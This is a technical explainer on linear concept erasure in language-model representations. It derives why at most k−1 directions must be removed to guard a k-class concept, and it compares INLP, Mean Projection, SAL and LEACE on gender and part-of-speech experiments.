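# How many directions linear concept erasure must remove: rank bounds and what they imply

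## What linear concept erasure is and what its rank counts

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for editing a machine learning model's internal vectors so that no linear predictor can recover a chosen property from them. The property might be the gender of the person a text describes, or a word's part of speech. The edit is linear, and usually removes the vectors' components along a set of directions. The rank of the edit is the number of directions removed. Published methods differ widely in rank, in one case by a factor of about a hundred for the same concept in the same model.

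### Gender in the vectors of short biographies

A language model represents an input at a given layer as a vector X of d numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. The base version of BERT, a language model used in much of the research on erasure, has d = 768. To represent a whole text, researchers often use the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a special marker at the start of the text.

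Many erasure experiments use the *Bias in Bios* dataset (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, the largest being professor (118,400 biographies) and the smallest rapper (1,406), and half are 72 words or shorter. The first sentence of each biography gives the person's occupation, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest. In the researchers' invented example, a nurse's biography mentions her university and her experience with weight loss surgery and diabetes. People usually write such texts in the third person, so the researchers took a binary gender label from the pronouns, a simplification that, as they note, erases people who do not fit it.

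A k-class concept is a property with k mutually exclusive labels, such as gender in this dataset, where k = 2. The usual encoding is a one-hot vector Z, which has a 1 in the position of the true label and 0 elsewhere. A linear predictor computes b + Wx from a representation x, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. A linear classifier picks the class with the highest score. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a linear classifier predicts gender from BERT vectors of the biographies with 99.32% accuracy, compared with 53.52% for always guessing the more common gender.

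### Why researchers erase concepts

One reason to erase a concept is fairness. Recruiters increasingly use software to sort candidates, so De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether a classifier recognises occupations equally well for men and women. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the percentages of women and men whom it classified correctly. The fewer women an occupation had, the worse the classifier tended to do on women relative to men. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns helped only partly. With their simplest text representation, a record of which words occur, the correlation between the gap and the proportion of women in the occupation fell from 0.85 to 0.74. They compare the remaining gender cues to the sound of players' shoes in an orchestra audition held behind a curtain.

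Erasure changes the vector instead of the words, so it can remove traces of gender that no list of forbidden words covers. Restricting erasure to linear predictors makes sense here because the last step of a typical classification network is a linear layer. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, reasoned that if gender cannot be read linearly from the vectors entering that layer, the layer cannot base its decision on gender. Privacy is another reason to erase a concept. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider hospitals that share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The same vectors can reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, which is evidence of past invasive treatment.

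The other main reason to erase a concept is to find out whether a model uses it. Probing, which trains a classifier to predict a property from a representation, shows only that the information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the property and observing how the model's behaviour changes. A linear probe was 85.12% accurate at predicting whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet erasing that information from BERT's last layer changed its word-prediction accuracy only from 94.00% to 94.21%, so BERT apparently did not rely on it at that layer. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags cut accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. The method remains in use. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, includes erasure as a way to estimate a concept's influence on predictions,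 and *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports one-direction erasures of negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT.

The number of removed directions matters in such experiments because removing directions damages a vector whatever those directions mean. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they removed equally many random directions. The control is reassuring for part of speech, where word prediction accuracy was still 89.65% after they removed 264 random directions. It is much less reassuring for the grammatical relations between words. Erasing these relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and lowered accuracy to 7.05%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%. Elazar and colleagues still count these relations among the properties that BERT needs, but the difference from the control is small, and an eraser that removed fewer directions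 would have given a cleaner test.

### Projection, null space and edit rank

An eraser is an affine map, r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d-by-d matrix and b is a vector. The same P and b apply to every input x. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) gives this as the general form of linear concept removal.

- A projection is a linear map that has no further effect when applied a second time: P² = P.
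- The null space of P is the set of vectors that P sends to zero: N(P) = {x : Px = 0}.
- The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs: rank(P) = dim{Px : x ∈ ℝᵈ}.
- The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to lie above their averages together: Cov(U, V) = E[(U − E[U])(V − E[V])], where E stands for the average.

If a coordinate of the representation X tends to be higher in women's biographies than in men's, it has positive covariance with the indicator for "woman". The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is the d-by-k table of covariances between the d coordinates and the k label indicators. A related summary is the class mean, the average representation of all inputs that share a label.

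A vector of three numbers is enough to show what removing one direction does. Take x = (2, 1, 5) and the direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. The amount of w in x is the dot product x·w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting that much of w gives

x − (x·w)w = (2, 1, 5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5).

The result has no component along w, as its dot product with w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Erasing (2.6, 1.8, 5), which differs from x only along w, gives the same result, so no later computation on the erased vectors can recover the difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to remove a single direction from word vectors.

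The edit is the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The part it removes is I − P = wwᵀ, with rows (0.36, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 0.64, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The second row is a multiple of the first and the third is all zeros, so wwᵀ has rank one. The edit rank, rank(I − P), counts the directions removed rather than the coordinates changed. The example changed two of the three numbers in x but removed one direction. In a BERT vector, an edit of rank one can slightly alter all 768 numbers.

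The example is an orthogonal projection, which moves each vector along w to the nearest point on the plane perpendicular to w. An oblique projection also moves vectors along w, but onto a different plane. For instance, moving x along w until its second coordinate is zero gives (1.25, 0, 5), and the vector (2.6, 1.8, 5) ends up at the same point. Both projections have the null space spanned by w and edit rank one, so edit rank alone does not determine how far an eraser moves the data.

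For any projection, orthogonal or oblique, the edit rank equals the dimension of the null space, and the output has d minus that many dimensions. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this equality does not hold for other maps. For example, if a map halves the first coordinate and leaves the others unchanged, I − P has rank one, but the map removes nothing because doubling the coordinate undoes it. The constant b does not affect the rank because it shifts all vectors equally.

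### Two definitions of guardedness

Removing w disables any classifier that scores gender by x·w alone, but a classifier with different weights may still predict gender from what is left. Erasure must therefore be judged against all linear predictors at once. The literature has two standards for this, both called guardedness.

Ravfogel and colleagues stated the older definition in 2020. A set of vectors is linearly guarded for a concept if no linear classifier can predict the labels from the vectors more accurately than always guessing the majority class. For the biographies in the 2022 experiment, no linear classifier may predict more than 53.52% of the genders correctly. Experimenters can only check the classifiers they train, and they accept accuracy slightly above that of the majority guess. Elazar and colleagues, for example, stopped erasing once the latest classifier's accuracy on held-out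 data came within one percentage point of the majority guess.

The newer definition comes from *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced least-squares concept erasure, and it replaces accuracy with loss. A loss function L assigns a penalty to a prediction given the true label. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their two penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The benchmark is the best constant predictor, which ignores the input and always returns the same scores. X linearly guards Z if, for every non-negative convex loss and every choice of b and W,

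E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ inf_c E[L(c, Z)],

where c ranges over constant predictions and inf denotes the lowest value that they can reach or approach. Under cross-entropy the best constant for the biographies assigns the two genders probabilities of 53.52% and 46.48%, at an average loss of about 0.691. Guardedness then requires that no linear predictor achieve a lower one, and it makes the corresponding demand for squared error and all the other convex losses.

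The two standards are not equivalent. Accuracy is not a convex loss, and it depends only on which side of a threshold a score falls, while a convex loss also depends on how far the score is from the threshold. Recent work, including that of He and colleagues, tends to use "linear guardedness" for the convex-loss version. Neither standard limits what nonlinear predictors can recover. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors in their 2022 experiments, a small neural network still recovered it with more than 90% accuracy.

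Jin and colleagues define the guarding rank as the smallest edit rank that satisfies a stated criterion of guardedness. This rank depends on the data, the predictors being guarded against, and the loss and baseline that define success, so a guarding rank is incomplete unless its criterion is stated.

### A hundred directions or one

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes its direction and repeats. New classifiers could still predict gender after repeated removals, and the researchers concluded that the gender subspace spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". On that view, earlier attempts to remove gender along one intuitive direction, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", had failed because they removed too few directions.

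In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough. They used an adversarial method to search for the best projection of edit rank one on BERT vectors of the biographies, compressed to 300 dimensions. The projection reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.32% to 52.48%, slightly below the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender. Removing the first direction INLP found in the same vectors left accuracy at 98.98%, and INLP had to remove about a hundred directions to have a similar effect. They also found a single sufficient direction in word vectors, and they note that these results contradict the earlier hypothesis.

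Other erasers give similarly low counts. Haghighatkhah and colleagues erased gender from word vectors with one projection, where INLP used 10 to 15. *LEACE* reports an experiment on part of speech, a concept with 18 labels, in which its eraser removed 17 directions from BERT's vectors. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess on the vectors that remained. The low counts fit a general upper bound of k − 1 directions for a concept with k labels, which is one for binary gender.

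Removing a single direction left linear classifiers unable to predict gender better than by guessing the majority class. INLP removed a different direction first, and a linear classifier could still predict gender almost perfectly from the remaining ones. It is hard to see how that could happen if gender had occupied only one direction to begin with.

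## Why at most k−1 directions are needed

Removing one direction can be enough to erase gender because linear erasure only has to make the class means equal. If the average vector of women's biographies differs from that of men's, the two averages differ along every direction that is not perpendicular to the line between them, which is nearly every direction. Removing each vector's component along that line eliminates all these differences at once. With k classes, the k means always fit in a flat space of k − 1 dimensions (two on a line, three in a plane), so removing at most k − 1 directions is enough to make them equal.

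The proof has four steps from *LEACE*, followed by a count. Here p_j is the fraction of inputs with label j, μ_j is the mean of class j, and μ = Σ_j p_jμ_j is the mean of all inputs. Every label occurs, so every p_j is positive.

### Equal class means imply guardedness

If all the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average loss for several predictions is at least the loss for their average. For example, suppose the loss is squared error and two inputs both have a true value of 1. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 have losses of 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Predicting 0.5 for both gives an average loss of 0.25.

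Now apply this to all inputs in class j. A linear predictor's average output on the class is b + Wμ_j, its output at the class mean, so

E[L(b + WX, Z) | Z = j] ≥ L(b + Wμ_j, j) = L(b + Wμ, j).

The equality holds because the class means are equal. The right-hand side is the penalty for a predictor that returns b + Wμ for every input. Averaging over the classes gives

E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + Wμ, Z)] ≥ inf_c E[L(c, Z)],

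which is the definition of linear guardedness.

The argument fails for accuracy, which is not convex. Suppose the representation is a single number and two classes are equally common. Class A takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and class B takes the values −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are zero, so a constant guess is optimal under every convex loss. But a classifier that assigns positive numbers to class A is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Training with cross-entropy would not find this rule, because the loss is lowest when the weight is zero, but the rule still exists. The k − 1 bound therefore applies to the convex-loss standard of guardedness but not, in general, to the older standard based on accuracy.

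### Guardedness implies equal class means

Proving the converse requires only one loss, cross-entropy. The predictor gives each class a score η_i and converts the scores into probabilities q_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j). The loss is −log q for the true class, and its derivative with respect to η_i is q_i − Z_i. The best constant predictor assigns each class its frequency, so q_i = p_i.

Starting from that constant, would small weights on X help? Let W_i be the weights in the score for class i. At W = 0, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to W_i is

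E[(p_i − Z_i)X] = p_iμ − p_iμ_i = −p_i(μ_i − μ).

If no linear predictor beats the constant predictor, this derivative must be zero for every class, so every μ_i equals μ. If some μ_i differs from μ, a small step W_i = εp_i(μ_i − μ) lowers the loss. This step raises the score of class i for inputs on that class's side of the overall mean.

*LEACE* proves this for a wider family of losses, whose partial derivatives must be bounded. The derivatives with respect to the scores of wrong classes must also never be zero and must not depend on which other class is the true one. Cross-entropy meets these conditions, so a representation that guards a concept under cross-entropy has equal class means. By Jensen's inequality, it then guards the concept under every convex loss.

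### Class means, covariances and the condition on P

Because Z is one-hot, E[XZ_j] = p_jμ_j. Column j of the cross-covariance matrix is therefore

Cov(X, Z_j) = p_jμ_j − p_jμ = p_j(μ_j − μ).

This is the derivative from the previous step, apart from the sign. Since p_j is positive, the column is zero exactly when μ_j = μ. So Σ_XZ = 0 exactly when all the class means are equal.

Equal class means are also equivalent to every linear predictor having the same average output in every class, a property that matters for fairness. Equal means imply equal average outputs because the average output in class j is b + Wμ_j. Conversely, the predictor that returns x has equal averages only if the class means are equal. Equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. In the example with values of 1 and −3, both classes average zero, but an employer who shortlisted everyone with a positive score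 would select three quarters of class A and only one quarter of class B.

Now apply an eraser, r(x) = Px + b. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, and a linear map can be taken outside it:

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The erased vectors guard Z if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0, which means the null space of P must contain the column space of Σ_XZ.

This condition determines what P must delete but not where P sends everything else. Among the erasers that satisfy it, LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible. The SPLICE eraser in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* has the same null space but preserves the covariance between X and a second variable, such as the occupation a classifier has to predict.

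### Counting the directions

The columns of Σ_XZ add up to zero:

Σ_j p_j(μ_j − μ) = μ − μ = 0.

Each column of Σ_XZ is therefore minus the sum of the others, so at most k − 1 columns are linearly independent. The matrix has d rows, so its rank r = rank(Σ_XZ) is at most the smaller of d and k − 1. Orthogonally projecting out the span of the columns guards the concept with edit rank r, so at most r directions need to be removed.

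The columns have the same span as the differences between class means, so r is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the means. Neither the span nor r depends on the class sizes. If a researcher resampled the biographies to include equal numbers of women and men, without changing either group's average vector, the direction to remove would stay the same.

Could some other affine map manage with fewer directions? Suppose that P sends a vector v to zero. Then (I − P)v = v, so v is among the outputs of I − P. The null space of P therefore always lies inside the range of I − P. For an eraser that guards the concept, the null space contains the r-dimensional span of the columns, and so

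rank(I − P) ≥ rank(Σ_XZ).

Jin and colleagues use the same step in a proof about Gaussian variables. The upper and lower bounds are equal, so the guarding rank for linear guardedness is exactly rank(Σ_XZ). This holds for all affine erasers, including those that stretch or rotate the vectors as well as flatten them.

The argument also shows that every guarding eraser P with the smallest possible rank(I − P) is a projection, and that all such erasers have the same null space. The span of the columns lies inside the null space of P, which lies inside the range of I − P. If rank(I − P) = r, the first and last of these spaces both have dimension r, so all three are the same. P then sends every output of I − P to zero, which means P(I − P) = 0, or P² = P. These projections differ only in their range, the subspace they project onto.

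The k − 1 bound follows from the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 in *LEACE*, although the paper does not state it as a theorem. The bound matches the part-of-speech experiment, which has 17 directions for 18 labels. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) remove a document's language or source from its vector so that comparisons between documents depend more on their content. They state explicitly that with C languages or sources, LEACE has a rank of at most C − 1.

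LEACE can also be used without labels. The k-means algorithm first sorts the vectors into K clusters, and LEACE then treats the cluster numbers as labels, so it removes at most K − 1 directions. If the clusters match the true classes, the eraser is the same as the one the true labels would give, however the clusters are numbered, because reordering the columns of Σ_XZ does not change their span. On a Swiss corpus in German, French and Italian, the versions with and without labels gave the same results to the reported precision, for how much language information remained and how well the vectors retrieved matching documents. The clusters had apparently recovered the three languages.

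### An example with three classes

Suppose that half of all inputs belong to class 1 and a quarter each to classes 2 and 3, with means

μ_1 = (1, 0), μ_2 = (−1, 2), μ_3 = (−1, −2).

The overall mean is (0, 0), so multiplying each class mean by its class's frequency gives the columns of Σ_XZ, which are (0.5, 0), (−0.25, 0.5) and (−0.25, −0.5). The columns always add up to zero, and any two of these are linearly independent, so the rank is two, which is k − 1.

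Removing one direction would not be enough. Removing the first coordinate leaves means of 0, 2 and −2, so a linear predictor can still tell classes 2 and 3 apart. Removing the second leaves 1, −1 and −1, so it can still tell class 1 from the other two. No other single direction works either, because the means form a triangle, and flattening a triangle along one direction gives a line segment, so the means still differ. This representation has only two coordinates, so erasing the concept erases everything. If the same triangle lay in BERT's 768-dimensional space, erasure would leave 766 dimensions.

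If the means are instead (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), the columns become (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The rank falls to one, and removing the second coordinate erases all three classes. Ordered labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" could plausibly produce this arrangement. Similarly, a hundred means spaced evenly around a circle lie in a plane, so the rank is two even though k − 1 is 99.

In *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants*, Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa (2026) give two conditions under which the rank reaches k − 1. The data must vary in at least k − 1 directions, and every non-constant combination of the label indicators must be correlated with at least one coordinate of X. They note that the second condition almost surely holds for continuous data. Three class means estimated from a finite sample will practically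 never lie exactly on a line, even if the true means do, so the computed rank is usually k − 1.

Some real concepts may have a lower rank. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, cite earlier work in which classifiers could predict some linguistic concepts from fewer dimensions than the concepts have classes. This does not settle the guarding rank, because the remaining dimensions may hold the same information. This happened in their own experiment on the biographies, where they fitted a logistic regression to predict gender from BERT's vectors and took the subspace spanned by its weights. Gender could be predicted as well from that subspace as from the full vectors, but new classifiers could also predict it from the remaining dimensions.

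### The same limit in discriminant analysis

Statisticians have long known the limit from linear discriminant analysis, a method that goes back to R. A. Fisher's work in 1936. It looks for directions along which the class means lie far apart compared with the spread inside each class, and it finds at most k − 1 of them. The method measures the separation of the means with the between-class scatter matrix, which in the notation used here is

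S_b = Σ_j p_j(μ_j − μ)(μ_j − μ)ᵀ.

Its columns span the same space as those of Σ_XZ. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) derives the limit as above, from the fact that the weighted deviations μ_j − μ sum to zero. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) recommends keeping the k − 1 leading directions and ignoring the rest.

Discriminant analysis and erasure have the same limit on the number of directions, but the directions generally differ. *A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) distinguishes the span of the differences between class means from the span of the discriminant directions. Multiplying the first by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix gives the second. This corrects for correlations between coordinates, which helps a classifier but gives the wrong directions to delete.

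For example, suppose two class means differ by (1, 0) and the within-class covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the discriminant direction is (1, −1). An orthogonal projection that removes (1, −1) changes the difference between the means to (0.5, 0.5), which a linear predictor can still use. Removing (1, 0) instead makes the two means equal.

Naowarat and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in HuBERT, a speech model, when they looked for subspaces that hold information about 39 speech sounds. Classifiers identified the sounds best from the subspaces found by discriminant analysis and logistic regression, but they could also identify them very well from what lay outside those subspaces. Much less information about the sounds remained outside the subspaces based on cross-covariance. Some remained even with LEACE, because the researchers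 tested on different recordings from those they used to find the subspaces.

### How the choice of labels changes the limit

The columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero because every input has exactly one label. A news article, however, can be about both politics and sport. If each topic has its own yes-or-no indicator, the columns need not sum to zero, and Keith-Norambuena and Bekios-Calfa show that L overlapping labels can reach rank L. This is consistent with the k − 1 limit because each of the L topics is a two-class concept that needs at most one direction.

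#### Numeric concepts

A concept can also consist of numbers, such as the latitude and longitude of a place. With k real coordinates, the k columns of Σ_XZ need not be linearly dependent, so erasure may need k directions. Jin and colleagues prove that erasing r independent Gaussian coordinates takes exactly r directions in a model where the representation mixes them with r noise coordinates.

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) contains an extreme case, in which a concept with four numeric coordinates is erased from a four-dimensional representation. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is invertible, so PΣ_XZ = 0 forces P to be zero, and the eraser deletes the whole representation. This happens even though some of the covariances are small, because a weak but nonzero covariance can require removing as many directions as a strong one.

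The guarantee is also weaker for numeric concepts. *LEACE* extends its result to them only for squared error, under which the best linear predictor has zero weights exactly when the cross-covariance is zero. Under other convex losses, a linear predictor can still benefit from the representation when the cross-covariance is zero. Let Z be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the representation be X = |Z|. The covariance is zero, so X does not help a linear predictor under squared error, and the guarding rank is zero.

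Now suppose the penalty is 1 per unit for guessing too high and 9 per unit for guessing too low. The best constant guess is 2, with an average penalty of 2. Guessing X is never too low and has an average penalty of only 1.5. X therefore carries information about Z, which coding the four values as separate classes would have exposed. The class means of X are then 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the guarding rank is one. The guarding rank for the same data therefore depends on whether the researcher treats Z as a number or as a set of labels.

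#### Two attributes at once

Two binary attributes, such as gender and race, can be coded separately or as four joint classes. Let G and R be indicators with values 0 and 1. Any four group means fit the formula

E[X | G, R] = α + βG + γR + δGR,

where α, β, γ and δ are vectors. The last of them, δ = μ_11 − μ_10 − μ_01 + μ_00, is the interaction term. It is the extra shift in the mean when both indicators are 1, beyond the sum of the two separate shifts.

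With separate coding, Σ_XZ contains one independent column for each attribute, so erasure takes at most two directions. If δ is zero, removing those directions makes all four group means equal. If δ lies outside the plane spanned by β and γ, the four means span three dimensions, so guarding the joint classes takes three directions, the k − 1 limit for k = 4.

Coding gender and race separately can completely miss differences between the joint classes. Suppose the four groups are equally large, white men and women of colour have mean v, and white women and men of colour have mean −v. Men and women then both average zero, as do white people and people of colour, so separate coding gives no direction to remove. Coding the same people as four joint classes requires removing one direction. If that direction remains, a linear predictor can partly predict which pair of groups someone belongs to.

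| Concept | Coding | Most directions needed (never more than d) |
|---|---|---|
| k mutually exclusive labels | one-hot | k − 1 |
| m binary attributes | separately | m |
| m binary attributes | as 2ᵐ joint classes | 2ᵐ − 1 |
| k real coordinates | as numbers | k |

Removing the additional directions may not make a classifier fairer. *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (Subramanian, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared the two codings on a hate-speech classifier for tweets, using a version of iterative nullspace projection. Each tweet's author had binary labels for gender, age, location and race, so the limit was 4 directions for separate coding and 15 for joint coding, which has 16 classes. Unfairness was measured as the average difference between the classifier's true positive rate for each group and its overall rate. When a 10% loss in performance was allowed, unfairness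 was 0.064 with joint coding and 0.076 with separate coding. When only a 5% loss was allowed, joint coding was slightly worse, at 0.083 compared with 0.079.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to protect all 80 groups defined by fixing one or more of the four attributes and leaving any others open, such as all women or all younger women in the United States. A straightforward extension of iterative nullspace projection removed 80 dimensions in every round, and the classifier's performance collapsed after four rounds. Each of the 80 groups is a union of some of the 16 joint classes, so its column in the cross-covariance matrix is the sum of those classes' columns. Removing at most 15 directions would therefore guard all 80 groups at once.

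## Erasers that remove exactly that many: LEACE, spectral removal and mean projection

Mean Projection, spectral attribute removal (SAL) and LEACE can all guard a concept with the smallest possible edit rank, rank(Σ_XZ). Every eraser of that rank deletes the same subspace, the column space of Σ_XZ, so the three differ only in where they map the vectors. That choice doesn't affect whether a linear predictor can predict the concept, but it can greatly affect a model that goes on using the vectors.

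### Mean Projection and SAL

Mean Projection comes from Haghighatkhah and colleagues. For two classes, it scales the difference between the class means to length one and subtracts each vector's component along it:

w = (μ_1 − μ_2) / ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖, r(x) = x − (x·w)w.

With k classes, mean projection removes k − 1 differences between class means. For words labelled feminine, masculine and neutral, the researchers used the neutral mean minus the feminine mean and the neutral mean minus the masculine mean. Such differences are not usually perpendicular, so projecting out one and then the other can leave the class means unequal. Removing their whole span at once avoids this problem. If the differences are the columns of a matrix M, the eraser is r(x) = x − MM⁺x. M⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix, and MM⁺ projects orthogonally onto the span of the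 columns.

SAL finds the directions with a singular value decomposition, Σ_XZ = USVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, and the singular values in S measure how strongly the representation covaries with the labels along each. Factorisation methods usually keep the directions with the most covariance. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Gold Doesn’t Always Glitter*, keep those with the least. The user decides how many of the leading directions to delete. Full-rank SAL deletes all r directions with non-zero singular values:

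r(x) = x − U_rU_rᵀx.

Deleting fewer directions leaves some difference between the class means. Any extra directions deleted are ones along which the means are already equal. At full rank, SAL is the same map as Mean Projection, because U_r and M have the same column space and only one orthogonal projection deletes exactly that subspace.

Means are sensitive to outliers, which matters if guardedness is measured by accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose projecting out the difference between the classes' Tukey medians. A point's Tukey depth is the smallest number of data points on one side of any plane through it, counting points on the plane, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. After this projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths.

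The guarantee is weak in high dimensions, because a class of n points in d dimensions may have a median of depth only n/(d + 1), rounded up. With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, this guarantees only 25 errors in 15,000 words. The researchers prove that no other choice of a single direction can guarantee much more, since for some datasets any single projection leaves only on the order of n/d errors. The median also takes a lot of computation to find, so they used means in their experiments.

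### The four steps of LEACE

LEACE deletes the same subspace obliquely, at a slant that depends on the correlations in the data. *LEACE* builds the map from four steps.

1. Centre: subtract the overall mean μ from x.
2. Whiten: multiply by W = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of X. Every direction in which the data vary now has variance one, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
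3. Project: find the part of the whitened vector that lies in the column space of WΣ_XZ. The matrix for this is Π = (WΣ_XZ)(WΣ_XZ)⁺.
4. Unwhiten: multiply that part by W⁺, which returns it to the original units, and subtract it from x.

Together the steps give

r(x) = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ).

The map's matrix is P = I − W⁺ΠW, and it satisfies the guarding condition PΣ_XZ = 0. Since ΠWΣ_XZ = WΣ_XZ, we have PΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ − W⁺WΣ_XZ, which is zero because X cannot covary with the labels along a direction in which it has no variance. I − P has the same rank as Π, which is r. Kiepura and colleagues computed the edit rank of their fitted erasers numerically and found it to be K − 1 for K clusters in every fit they checked.

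With two classes the formula is easier to interpret. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and let β = Σ_XX⁻¹δ. Then

r(x) = x − [β·(x − μ) / (β·δ)] δ.

Up to scale, β is the vector of coefficients in a linear regression that predicts the label from x. It also points in the discriminant direction, which is good for measuring the concept but is the wrong direction to remove. LEACE therefore measures the concept along β and subtracts along δ, whereas Mean Projection does both along δ. The two erasers coincide when δ and β are parallel, as they are if the data are white.

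### Why one map is best under every norm

LEACE minimises the average squared distance between a vector and its erased version. Squared distance depends on the units, and a researcher might care ten times as much about one coordinate as about another. More generally, the squared size of a change v can be measured as vᵀMv, where M is any matrix for which this is never negative. The same LEACE eraser is optimal for every such M.

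To see why, choose axes along which M is diagonal. The average change is then a weighted sum,

m_1E[(X′_1 − X_1)²] + … + m_dE[(X′_d − X_d)²],

where X′ is the erased vector and no weight is negative. Row i of P determines X′_i and affects no other coordinate. The guarding condition also splits up, since it requires each X′_i on its own to be uncorrelated with Z. So the problem becomes d separate problems, and a weight cannot change the solution to any of them.

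Each separate problem is to find the linear combination of X's coordinates that is closest to X_i on average while being uncorrelated with Z. Random variables with mean zero behave like vectors whose dot product is their covariance, so uncorrelated variables are perpendicular, and the closest allowed variable is an orthogonal projection of X_i. Orthogonal projection is linear, so the closest allowed variable to X_1 + X_2 is the sum of the closest ones to X_1 and X_2. Rotating the axes therefore gives the same map.

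Whitening turns covariances into ordinary dot products, so LEACE can find this map with an orthogonal projection in whitened space. The solution is unique if M and Σ_XX both have full rank. The result covers only affine erasers and the average change over the data. A model may be much more sensitive to some small changes than to others.

### Four points, two erasers

For example, suppose the four points (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) are equally likely and have labels z of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The first coordinate, x_1, is unrelated to the label, and the second is x_2 = x_1 + z. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so an eraser has to delete the second axis.

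Mean Projection and SAL set the second coordinate to zero. The squared changes are 4, 0, 0 and 4, an average of 2.

For LEACE, Σ_XX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and δ = (0, 2), so β = (−2, 2). The formula then subtracts (0, x_2 − x_1), which is (0, z), and sends each point to (x_1, x_1). The squared change is 1 for every point. LEACE replaces the deleted coordinate, x_2, with the best guess from x_1, which contains no information about the label because x_1 contains none.

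Both erasers have edit rank one and leave the points on a line, but the orthogonal one has twice the mean squared change.

### Part of speech at every layer

To compare the erasers inside language models, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from the vectors entering every layer. The researchers scrubbed part of speech from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models, using labels from an automatic tagger. Erasing at one layer changes the vectors at the next, so they fitted the erasers from the first layer to the last, each on vectors already changed by the earlier erasures.

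As a control, they also projected out a random subspace whose dimension equals the rank of the cross-covariance matrix. The table gives each model's loss at predicting text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
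| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Random erasure raised the loss by at most 0.09 bits, so the number of directions removed did not cause the damage. LEACE and SAL also removed the same number of directions, but SAL raised the loss more in every model. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose by 1.04 bits with LEACE and by 2.55 bits with SAL. A researcher who had used only SAL would have put the model's dependence on part of speech at more than twice the LEACE figure.

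The comparison is partly confounded because SAL, as the researchers ran it, also fails to restore the overall mean μ. LEACE subtracts μ before computing what to remove, whereas SAL and Mean Projection remove part of μ as well. Kiepura and colleagues found that restoring the mean after an orthogonal projection of document vectors had a negligible effect. The slant of the projection is therefore the more likely cause, although a language model could be more sensitive to a shifted mean than document retrieval is.

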